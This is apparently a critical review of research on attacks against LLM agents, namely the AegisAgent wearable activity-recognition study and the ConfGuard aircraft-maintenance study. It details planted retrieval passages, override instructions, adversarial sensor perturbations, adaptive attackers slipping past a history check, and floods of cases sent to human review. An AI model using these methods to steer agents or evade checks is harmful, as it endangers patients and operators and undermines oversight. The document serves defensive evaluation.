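In a case study, attacks lowered accuracy from 92.13% to 52.67%, from 88.47% to 47.92% and from 85.26% to 45.27%, a loss of about 40 percentage points each time. These figures limit the possible values of the attack success rate (ASR), which here is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. In the first pair, accuracy fell by 39.46 points from 92.13%, so the ASR was at least about 43%. It would be higher if the attack also corrected some wrong answers by accident, but only 7.87% of answers were wrong before the attack, so the ASR cannot exceed about 51%.

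Without a defence, the ASR in the main experiment was between 59.0% and 63.5%. The first pair of accuracies must therefore come from weaker attacks or a more robust system, and it does not show the average effect of the fifteen attacks.

Wang and colleagues also gave each attack a harm score from 1 to 5, sorted the attacks into four groups and concluded that hybrid attacks are the worst. But two of the three hybrid attacks, hedging (their "semantic drift") and mislabelled examples, leave the sensor data alone. The last column moves them to the text and prompt groups, where they belong:

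| Group | Harm scores of the attacks | Published mean | Mean after regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Synonyms 2.6, typing errors 2.8 | 2.70 | 3.13 |
| Prompt | Eight attacks, from 2.9 to 3.1 | 3.00 | 3.09 |
| Signal | Noise 3.5, drift 3.6 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Hybrid | Mislabelled examples 3.8, hedging 4.0, combined attack 4.1 | 3.97 | 4.10 |

After regrouping, text attacks are no longer less harmful than prompt attacks. The claim about hybrid attacks now depends on a single attack, which scored only 0.1 more than hedging alone. The scores for signal attacks are also hard to compare with the others, because stronger noise or steeper drift would presumably do more harm, and the catalogue doesn't say how strong the noise was or how steep the drift was.

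One attack appends a long, irrelevant story to the prompt, which makes it a rough control. It scored 3.0 for harm, while appending an instruction to override the task scored 2.9 and typing errors scored 2.8. The override should have stood out if obedience to hostile instructions were the main danger. The similar scores suggest that the systems are fragile and make mistakes when almost anything in the input changes, though this is only a hint because these are harm scores and not success rates. At least seven of the fifteen attacks (noise, drift, synonyms, typing errors, hedging, conflicting labels and the irrelevant story) contain no injected task and no chosen answer. The overall ASR, as an average over all fifteen, therefore mostly measures robustness to bad input and, to a much lesser extent, prompt injection in the strict sense.

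### The defence and its results

The defence, also called AegisAgent, works in three stages:

1. It cleans the input by evening out extreme sensor readings and by removing or playing down words on lists of suspect terms.
2. It checks the cleaned prompt against the sensor data for conflicts in meaning and timing.
3. If the conflict is large enough, a language model, Gemma-2-9B, reasons about the activity along several separate lines. The software takes the median of their scores, and an objection from any one line triggers another attempt.

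A planning component chooses the repairs using the memory described earlier. The second stage should work best when someone has altered the text, because the genuine readings will contradict it. It should be less effective against false readings, since an accurate description of a false signal agrees with that signal. Separate success rates for each attack would have tested this.

Wang and colleagues report that the defence detected 85% of attacks on average and reduced the ASR by 30%. The reduction is in percentage points and comes to 28.9 on their printed figures. In relative terms, the ASR fell by almost half, from 61.1% to 32.2%. The table gives the results for each labelling model, averaged over the five systems:

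| Labelling model | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Lowest and highest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 29.5% | 27.2%, 33.4% |
| Gemini | 63.5% | 32.0% | 29.0%, 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.7% | 31.4% | 29.3%, 34.6% |
| LLaMA-2 | 59.0% | 35.8% | 33.1%, 41.5% |

The defence can use the model's answer to the clean prompt "when available". Otherwise, it reconstructs a clean prompt from stored examples. The evaluation contains no record of which method the defence used. A wrist monitor under attack would have no clean answer, so if the tests supplied one, the results would overstate how well the defence repairs the damage.

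### Results that do not fit together

The table above has no range for the ASR without a defence because the published rate is identical for all five systems. With GPT-4o as the labelling model, for example, attacks succeeded 62.2% of the time against each of HARGPT, LLaSA, ContextGPT, MotionGPT and IMUGPT 2.0. Systems with such different inputs are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point, yet these do for every labelling model. The researchers may have measured one rate for each labelling model and copied it to every system, or averaged over the systems. Either way, the results do not show which system is most vulnerable without a defence.

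Wang and colleagues nevertheless rank IMUGPT 2.0 as the most vulnerable system, which is true only of the attack success rates with the defence. They rank MotionGPT as the most resistant, but its average attack success rate with the defence, 32.4%, is the second highest of the five. They also describe GPT-4o and Gemini as the most robust labelling models, although these two had the highest rates without the defence.

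The comparison with rival defences has a larger problem. The researchers report a recovery rate, which measures how well a defence repairs the errors that attacks introduce. Their own figure matches the obvious formula, in which ASR₀ is the rate without a defence and ASR₁ the rate with one:

Recovery rate = (ASR₀ − ASR₁) / ASR₀

For AegisAgent this gives (62.2 − 27.2) / 62.2 = 56.3%, exactly as published. Solving the formula for ASR₀ shows what the rate without a defence would have to be in each test:

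| Defence | Attacks detected | Recovery rate | ASR with defence | Implied ASR without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 44.1% | 7.9% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| Sensor noise removal and adversarial training | 58.7% | 15.8% | 66.1% | 78.5% |
| Detection of sensor–text conflicts, without repair | 64.9% | 21.7% | 60.4% | 77.1% |
| AegisAgent | 93.0% | 56.3% | 27.2% | 62.2% |

No published rate for an undefended system is as high as 77%. The text-only defence supposedly left an ASR of 74.3%, which is higher than the 59.0–63.5% reported for systems with no protection. A bad defence can raise the ASR, for example by rewriting harmless prompts, but it would be strange for it to do so while also correcting 7.9% of the errors. The rival defences may have been tested against harder attacks, or the researchers may have calculated their recovery rates differently.

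AegisAgent's own figures in this comparison, 93.0% and 27.2%, are its results for ContextGPT with GPT-4o, the best of the 20 combinations. They are not averages either, although the text calls them that. A fairer comparison would use AegisAgent's true average ASR of 32.2% and apply the best rival's recovery rate to the same starting point of 61.1%. The rival's ASR would then be about 48%, and AegisAgent's lead would shrink from 33 percentage points to 16.

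The defences chosen for comparison also favour it. SafeDecoding, the named example of a text-only defence, targets jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to make a model answer a harmful request, but an attack that produces a false "sit" label involves no such request. Removing sensor noise cannot help with the twelve attacks that don't alter the signal. A defence built for prompt injection would have been a harder test.

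The time measurements are also difficult to believe. Wang and colleagues report an added delay of 78.6 milliseconds per query, of which the repeated reasoning takes 8.4. If that figure is averaged over all queries and the reasoning runs on 20% of them, as their table indicates, each use takes 42 milliseconds. To produce one token, a graphics processor must read the model's weights, which for Gemma-2-9B occupy about 18 GB at the usual precision. Their RTX 3090 reads at most about 936 GB a second, so one token takes roughly 20 milliseconds. Compressing the weights and sharing them among the workstation's three processors would speed this up, but 42 milliseconds would still be very short for several lines of written reasoning. The measurement may leave out some calls to the language model.

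### False alarms on clean readings

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the defence flags clean inputs. Without that figure, readers cannot rule out that it flags every input, which would give a detection rate of 100%. Their "detection accuracy" probably covers only attacked inputs, because it fell to 7–8% when they removed the repeated reasoning. If half the test inputs had been clean, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 50%.

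The wrist monitor processes 900 windows an hour. If the defence wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would try to repair 45 genuine readings every hour, while an actual attack might occur once a year. Whether these false alarms matter depends on what the repairs do to a correct description, which the study didn't test.

The cleaning stage might even remove a fall. It treats readings more than 2.5 median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median as extreme. The MAD is the typical distance of a reading from the median. If the man's acceleration has a median of 1 g and a MAD of 0.05 g, any reading more than 0.125 g from the median is extreme. His fall dips to 0.3 g and peaks at 3.4 g, which are 14 and 48 MADs from the median. Wang and colleagues state that the cleaning preserves legitimate movement, but none of the label lists in their sample prompts includes a fall. The defence would need to be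 tested on falls before anyone installed it in a fall detector.

The main results also omit accuracy without an attack, so readers cannot calculate from the ASR how many answers remain correct. In *SensingAgents*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a single language-model agent based on HARGPT on seven activities. It was a poor monitor even without an attack, with an accuracy of 50.5%. If an attack with an ASR of 62.2% corrected no answers by accident, it would lower that accuracy to 19%, whereas it would lower an accuracy of 92.13% to 35%.

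### What the experiment still supports

Despite the errors above, the main finding is still reasonable to believe. Tampering with the input probably often changed the labels that models of that generation produced from prompts like those in the appendix. The attacks were simple, but every published ASR without a defence is near 60%, and the case-study accuracies fell by about 40 points. Nearly all of the measurements suggest that the systems were not robust.

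The experiment gives weaker support for the defence. The ASR fell by between 17.5 and 35 points in all 20 combinations, so cleaning and cross-checking the input probably help against these fifteen attacks, but about a third of the previously correct answers still became wrong. The defence was better at detecting attacks than at repairing the input. In the best combination, it caught 93.0% of attacks, but 27.2% still changed a correct answer. Since it missed only 7.0%, at least roughly a fifth of attacks produced a wrong label after being detected. For the wrist monitor, alerting the carer to a suspicious input might be safer than repairing it silently, provided that false alarms are rare.

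The published figures are not enough to rank the five systems or the points of attack. They also do not show how often an attacker could make a system output a label of the attacker's choice.

### Later tests of activity recognition

The experiment has not yet had the outside checks that could settle these questions. As of February 2026, the preprint's public listing showed a single version, submitted on 24 December 2025, with no conference, journal or released code. No replication appears to have been published since.

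Related work covers only parts of the problem. *WearGuard* (2025), a defence for conventional wearable AI, reportedly recovers over 85% of clean accuracy against four adversarial attacks, but it does not cover hostile text. Its figure is also a different measure from the 15.8% recovery rate of the classical defences in *AegisAgent*. *Devil in the Lens* includes more than 200 photographs taken with Meta smart glasses, but these test whether models follow writing in a scene, not whether they recognise movement.

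Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) come closer in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, although they did not set out to study attacks. They examined whether a language model follows the sensors or the wearer when the two conflict, as when the readings indicate walking but the wearer claims to be sitting at a desk. Each prompt contained four possible answers, 14 numerical features of the movement and one false statement from the wearer. The 144 activity questions used data generated from statistical distributions rather than recordings.

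Four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters chose the user's false answer in 90–100% of cases and the answer that the sensor data supported in at most 1.6%. The false statement was an ordinary sentence with no instruction, much like the misleading context in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. A care note saying that the man is sitting down might therefore be enough to hide his fall from such a model.

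The models may have been unable to interpret the sensor data. In a check across all the study's domains, their accuracy with sensor data and no false statement was only 28.6–40.5%, where guessing would give 25%. A model that gets almost no information from the sensors has little basis for rejecting a user's false statement. Zhang and colleagues conclude much the same, attributing the behaviour to an encoding limitation rather than a judgement about who is trustworthy. They also tested health questions in which the prompt labelled each measurement and gave the person's usual value, for example a resting heart rate of 95 against a normal 65. On these questions, Qwen3-4B's answers matched the sensor data in 55% of cases and the user's statement in 15%.

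The health and activity questions differ in more than format, so the researchers also put numerical data into words while keeping the task the same. Across all domains, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 4.0% to 15.5% but left Qwen3-4B at 15.1%. Clearer descriptions therefore help some models but are not a dependable defence.

Zhang and colleagues also weakened the user's influence by altering the models' internal activations. In two models, accuracy on the activity questions rose from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%. This is an improvement, as they say, but it only brings the models to the level of guessing among four answers. The change removed much of the false statement's effect without making the sensor data any more useful. The wrist monitor would then give a random answer instead of one chosen by the attacker.

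To address the problem of unreadable numbers, Zheng and colleagues use separate agents for sensors on the arm, wrist, belt and pocket, and give each agent signal-processing tools that calculate such things as step frequency. Another agent argues for a more active interpretation, a second argues for a more static one, and a third decides. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this system reached 79.5% accuracy, against 30.2% for a single agent that received the original data. Sitting and standing remained hard to separate even without tampering, with error rates of 25% and 22% between them.

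Comparing several sensors could in principle expose a false reading from one of them, and a model could check a false note against the calculated features. But Zheng and colleagues did not test an attack, and agents that read one another's reports could also pass on hostile text. The system is also slow, taking 23–83 seconds per sample, depending on the language model. Because a new two-second window begins every second, it would have to run 23–83 analyses at once to keep up with one wearer.

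## Text and sensor attacks compared on one maintenance agent

Wang and colleagues published only average success rates for their text and sensor attacks. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports separate rates for an agent that reads engine data, looks up repair manuals and orders maintenance. The main experiment uses simulated engines and Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open language model. The defence proposed in the paper is also called ConfGuard.

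### From engine readings to a work order

The agent works from an estimate of remaining useful life, the time left before a machine fails or can no longer do its job (Mode and Hoque, 2020, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*). Arunkumar and colleagues count it in cycles, which for an aircraft engine are in effect flights, and cap it at 125. A neural network estimates it from the last 30 cycles of sensor data. The network has the same role as the translator *g* in the wrist monitor, but it gives the language model an estimate of remaining life instead of a description of the readings.

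Software then puts an interval around the estimate *R*. On undisturbed data, an interval of 27.89 cycles either side should contain the true value about 90% of the time:

*L* = *R* − 27.89 and *U* = *R* + 27.89

A fixed rule turns the interval into one of three urgency classes:

- Maintain now, if *U* < 25.
- No action, if *L* > 60.
- Inspect, in every other case.

The language model also chooses an urgency class, fills in the part numbers, technician and time slot on the work order, and writes the justification.

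The rule as printed would almost never trigger maintenance, because *U* is below 25 only if the estimated remaining life is below −2.89 cycles, and an engine cannot have a negative life. The experiments seem to have used *L* < 25 instead, which triggers maintenance once the estimate falls below about 53 cycles. Arunkumar and colleagues use that condition to calculate how far an attacker has to push a healthy engine's estimate, and their results make little sense without it. They describe the rule as triggering urgent action only when even the optimistic end of the interval is dangerous, but the version they apparently tested requires only the pessimistic end to be dangerous, which makes false alarms easier to cause.

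### Three goals and four attacks

An attacker may want to suppress maintenance that an engine needs or force maintenance that it doesn't. Mode and Hoque described both aims in 2020. Needless work wastes money and flight time, while delayed work may lead to engine failure. Because ConfGuard passes suspicious cases to a human planner, an attacker can also try to make it do so constantly.

The attacker can plant passages among the manuals, alter the sensor data, or do both, but cannot change the neural network, the rule or the monitoring software. Arunkumar and colleagues tested four attacks:

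- Urgency text: a planted passage argues for the wrong urgency class.
- Field text: a planted passage leaves the urgency alone but corrupts the part number, the technician's certification or the time slot.
- False readings: a small disturbance in the sensor data changes the estimated life.
- Combined attack: the disturbance comes with a passage that blames the odd readings on a faulty instrument.

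Field text resembles agent data injection, as Choi and colleagues define it, only if the model mistakes the planted value for data the system supplied.

### One disturbance for every window

The false readings come from a universal perturbation, a single disturbance that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any window of data. Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, introduced the method for estimates of remaining life. They looked for a disturbance *δ* that makes the estimate at least 10% too high for as many windows *x* as possible:

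*R*(*x* + *δ*) > 1.1 × true remaining life, with every entry of *δ* between −0.01 and 0.01

They had scaled each sensor's readings to run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 1% of the sensor's range. Their program goes through the training windows one at a time. If the current disturbance fails on a window, the program adds the smallest change that would work and trims the result back to the limit.

The share of estimates at least 10% too high rose from 28.41% to 86.86%. A disturbance computed on a different type of network raised it to 85.05%, so an attacker could prepare one without access to the target. But the 10% threshold is lenient. For an engine with 20 cycles left, an estimate of 23 would meet it, whereas ConfGuard's rule would cancel all action only at an estimate above 87.89.

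The difficulty with overlapping windows described earlier remains even if the attacker uses one disturbance for every window. Consecutive windows in *ConfGuard* share 29 of their 30 cycles, and each reading moves back one place in the next window, where the disturbance may have a different value. The attacker would therefore need a program that alters the windows on their way to the network.

Basak and colleagues designed their disturbance to raise the estimate and so delay maintenance. Arunkumar and colleagues instead searched for the disturbance that made the network's errors largest, which lowered the estimate by 65.3 cycles on average. Their main sensor results therefore concern needless maintenance and provide very little evidence about attacks that hide failures, which are more dangerous.

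### A truthful estimate in a false order

A worked example in *ConfGuard* shows why checking the numbers in a work order is not enough. The network predicts that an engine has 70 cycles left, so the interval runs from 42.1 to 97.9 and the rule calls for an inspection. The agent then retrieves a planted passage that cites a manufacturer's service bulletin and includes an instruction to replace the unit before the next shift. As a result, the language model writes an order that names the right engine and reports a remaining life of 70 cycles but requests immediate maintenance.

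A check on the reported value would approve the order because 70 lies between 42.1 and 97.9. ConfGuard's decision check compares the urgency class in the order with the class the rule derives from the interval. "Maintain now" does not match "inspect", so the software rejects the order. The language model gets one more attempt with a restricted choice of actions, and if that fails too, the case goes to a human. The planted text cannot influence the comparison because the interval comes from the sensor data alone.

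### Each defence stops a different attack

Arunkumar and colleagues compared this decision check with two others. A provenance check tracks whether a value in the order came from retrieved text. A history check compares the estimated life with earlier estimates for the same engine. All of the defended set-ups below share a defensive prompt that includes the decision rule, which the undefended agent never receives. The figures are attack success rates from 300 queries per attack, except for the last column, which gives the share of undisturbed cases sent to a human:

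| Set-up | Urgency text | Field text | False readings | Combined | Clean cases sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.52 | not applicable |
| Defensive prompt only | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.67 | not applicable |
| Provenance check | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Decision check | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| History check | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
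| Decision and history checks | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| All three checks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The undefended agent ordered an overhaul on all 300 clean queries regardless of the engine's estimated life, so falsifying the estimate could not change its decision. Its attack success rate of 0.00 for false readings is therefore not evidence of resistance. The scoring counts only two outcomes as harmful: immediate maintenance for an engine with more than 60 cycles left, and no action for one with fewer than 25. An overhaul apparently counted as an inspection, which is free in the cost model, so the agent's cost was $0 even though it was already doing the needless work that the attacker wants. Its error rate on clean queries, 0.68, is a better measure of its quality.

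The provenance check stopped every corrupted field because a planted part number is copied from retrieved text. It had no effect on false readings, since the resulting order uses a permitted tool and contains nothing from a suspicious source. It also missed the urgency text, which leads the model to choose a different but legitimate class. The check may be harder to apply in practice, because genuine part numbers also come from manuals. It raised no false alarms here, but the manuals were 500 passages generated from templates.

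The defensive prompt alone had already lowered the success of field text from 0.76 to 0.18. Without such a prompt, models seem to accept false details more readily than they change a decision. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a similar pattern when five models wrote maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Planted text that supplied false information succeeded in 97% of trials, while text that told the model to disregard part of its instructions succeeded in 58%. Requests to leave information out succeeded in 27%. (They call this suppression, but it removes a detail from the document and does not cancel the maintenance.)

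These rates may be somewhat too high. Watson and colleagues searched each output for the planted content, so they may have counted a model as deceived when it quoted a false value to warn about it. In one procurement test, Claude Sonnet rejected a false price and repeated it in its warning.

With the decision check, attacks using urgency text have a success rate of 0.00 by construction. Arunkumar and colleagues count an attack as successful if it makes the order's urgency class differ from the rule's class, and the check rejects exactly those orders. They say the figure measures only whether their software carries out the comparison correctly, which it did. They found no malformed orders in 8,400 calls to the model.

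The same check helps the attacker when the sensor readings are false. The disturbance made the rule call for immediate maintenance on every attacked query. Without the check, the language model chose an inspection instead in 102 of 300 cases. The check rejected those inspections and had the model try again, and the attack's success rate rose from 0.54 to 0.88. That is probably the maximum, because some of the scored queries involved engines that really were close to failure and did need maintenance. The result therefore suggests that every healthy engine in the sample received a needless maintenance order.

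The second attempt is useful on clean data because the model often breaks the rule even without an attack. Qwen3-14B's first answer was wrong on 41% of clean queries, and the rates for four other open models ranged from 46% to 65%, mostly because they chose an inspection when the rule required a stronger action. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed the second attempt, the combined checks sent 46% of clean cases to a human instead of 8%. On the second attempt, all 951 rejected answers matched the class the rule required. The language model therefore no longer decides urgency, but it still chooses the part numbers, technicians and time slots, which the decision check does not protect.

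### Checking an estimate against the engine's past

The history check relies on the fact that an engine cannot regain life as it runs, and each cycle uses up at most one cycle of what remains. Suppose the check accepted an estimate *Rᵢ* made *jᵢ* cycles ago. If that estimate was right and the engine has aged normally, it should now have *Rᵢ* − *jᵢ* cycles left. The software does this for the last 30 accepted estimates and takes the median:

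*A* = median of (*Rᵢ* − *jᵢ*)

It sends the case to a human if the new estimate differs from *A* by more than a tolerance. For engines near the 125-cycle cap, the upper limit allows the estimate to stay unchanged. Another test catches intervals that extend too far below zero.

The tolerance is about 20 cycles. If the engine's history in the earlier example implies 70 cycles and the disturbance lowers the estimate to 4.7, the difference is 65.3 and the software stops the order. This check cut the success rate of false readings from 0.54 to 0.08. With both this check and the decision check, the rate was 0.12, because the decision check again enforced the false readings that got through.

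Arunkumar and colleagues set the tolerance so that, on average, the software would send at most 5% of a healthy data stream to a human. It sent 2.7% of all 10,196 test windows. The 8% in the table is higher because those queries came from the later part of each engine's life, when the estimates are noisier.

They also tested an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts a single window to stay within its limits. These are the shares of healthy windows that ended in a needless maintenance order when the software followed the rule directly, without a language model:

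| Defence | Fixed disturbance | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | not applicable |
| Network trained on attacked data | 0.037 | 0.485 |
| Statistical outlier detector | 0.000 | 0.504 |
| History check | 0.006 | 0.046 |

The outlier detector fails against the informed attacker because data can look statistically normal and still produce a very wrong estimate. A test using only the fixed disturbance would miss this failure and make the detector look like the best choice. The history check limits changes to the estimate itself, so an attacker who stays within the tolerance can move it only a short way at a time.

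A patient attacker can repeat that short move. Each false estimate that passes the check enters the engine's history, which the check then uses to judge later estimates. Arunkumar and colleagues calculate that the attacker needs at least 3.4 windows to push an engine from the cap to a false alarm. It should usually take longer, because the median of 30 estimates moves slowly. This attacker caused false alarms on 0.638 of healthy windows, and the check caught none of the attacks before the first needless order. With a history of five estimates, the false-alarm rate was 0.868. These rates are upper bounds, because the test assumes an idealised attacker who can set the estimate to any value that the disturbance can reach.

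The check gave no protection when the patient attacker wanted to hide failing engines, with a success rate of 0.221 with or without it. The abstract of *ConfGuard* reports that the check "closes suppression", lowering it from 0.151 to 0, but that result applies to an attacker who alters one window after an honest history. The neural network limited the patient attacker, because the disturbance could typically push its output up by only 8.8 cycles, compared with 67.0 down. Failing engines would be easier to hide if the network were easier to push upwards.

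Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, so that the attacker could not alter it in between. This lowered the false-alarm rate from 0.638 to 0.480. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 0.655, slightly worse than the original 0.638, because the reference was too old to track the engine. The single-window results were also weaker on real data from an air-production unit on the Porto metro, but the attacker could still hide 18.3% of failing windows and cause false alarms on 10.4% of healthy ones.

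### Sending every decision to a human

When the history check flags a case, a person has to review it. An attacker who only wants to disrupt maintenance can therefore try to trigger the check as often as possible. Arunkumar and colleagues computed a disturbance for this purpose, and it sent 96.1% of queries to a human. The ordinary disturbance comes close to that rate. The check let through only 5.7% of the healthy windows that this disturbance altered, so about 94% must have gone to a human. An attack that counts as a failure in the main results table can therefore still succeed at disrupting maintenance.

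Arunkumar and colleagues allow 30 minutes and $45 for each case the software passes on. For a fleet that needs 100 decisions a day, the attack creates about 48 hours of extra work every day. Operators would notice such a jump, so the attacker gives up secrecy. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest using the jump to detect the attack, but they did not test a detector or a limit on how many cases the software may pass on.

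MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems already covers this goal. Its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* includes flooding an agent with actions that need human review, and *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes victims who lose confidence in a system and end up doing its work by hand. *Escalate or Close* (2026) reports a similar weakness in software that screens web requests for attacks. Harmless requests with added padding can fill the slower tier that examines difficult cases.

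OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software-security organisation, lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as a threat. It recommends automating low-risk decisions and leaving high-risk anomalies to people. This is hard for the maintenance system because it would estimate an engine's risk from the same readings that the attacker has falsified. It would need another source, such as a recent physical inspection, to decide which cases can wait.

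### Whether urgency is the right field to protect

ConfGuard counts a text attack as successful in its main sense only if it changes the urgency class, the one field that the decision check protects. Arunkumar and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they drew the threat around their defence, and they answer it with costs:

| Error | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Missed maintenance on a failing engine | $50,000 |
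| Needless maintenance on a healthy engine | $200, plus downtime |
| Wrong part, technician or time slot | About $100 to $2,000 |

They conclude that errors in urgency carry ten to a hundred times more expected loss than errors in the other fields. This is persuasive for missed maintenance, which costs $50,000, at least 25 times as much as any error in the other fields. Even that figure seems low for an aircraft engine.

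The argument that field errors cost less does not hold for needless maintenance. Needless maintenance is assumed to cost $200 before downtime, which is near the bottom of the $100 to $2,000 range for field errors. Expected loss also depends on how often an attack succeeds. If the undefended agent's rate of 0.39 for urgency text applied to false alarms alone, the expected loss would be 0.39 × $200 = $78 per attacked query, before downtime. The rate of 0.76 for field text gives an expected loss of $76 to $1,520. On these figures, corrupting a field usually does more damage than causing a false alarm.

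The range for field errors also assumes that someone notices the mistake and corrects it at the next visit. That is reasonable for a part that doesn't fit, but less so for one that fits and later fails. The costs are assumed rather than measured, so an operator would need to replace them with local figures before deciding which fields to leave unprotected.

Arunkumar and colleagues' cost estimates also suggest that the decision check does harm in the most important case, when an attacker quietly raises the estimated life of failing engines. The estimated cost was $174 per decision with the history check alone, and $840 with the decision check and its second attempt added. The cost rose because the software made the model choose "no action" when it was unsure. They suggest dropping the second attempt for engines whose history puts them near the danger threshold, but they have not tested this.
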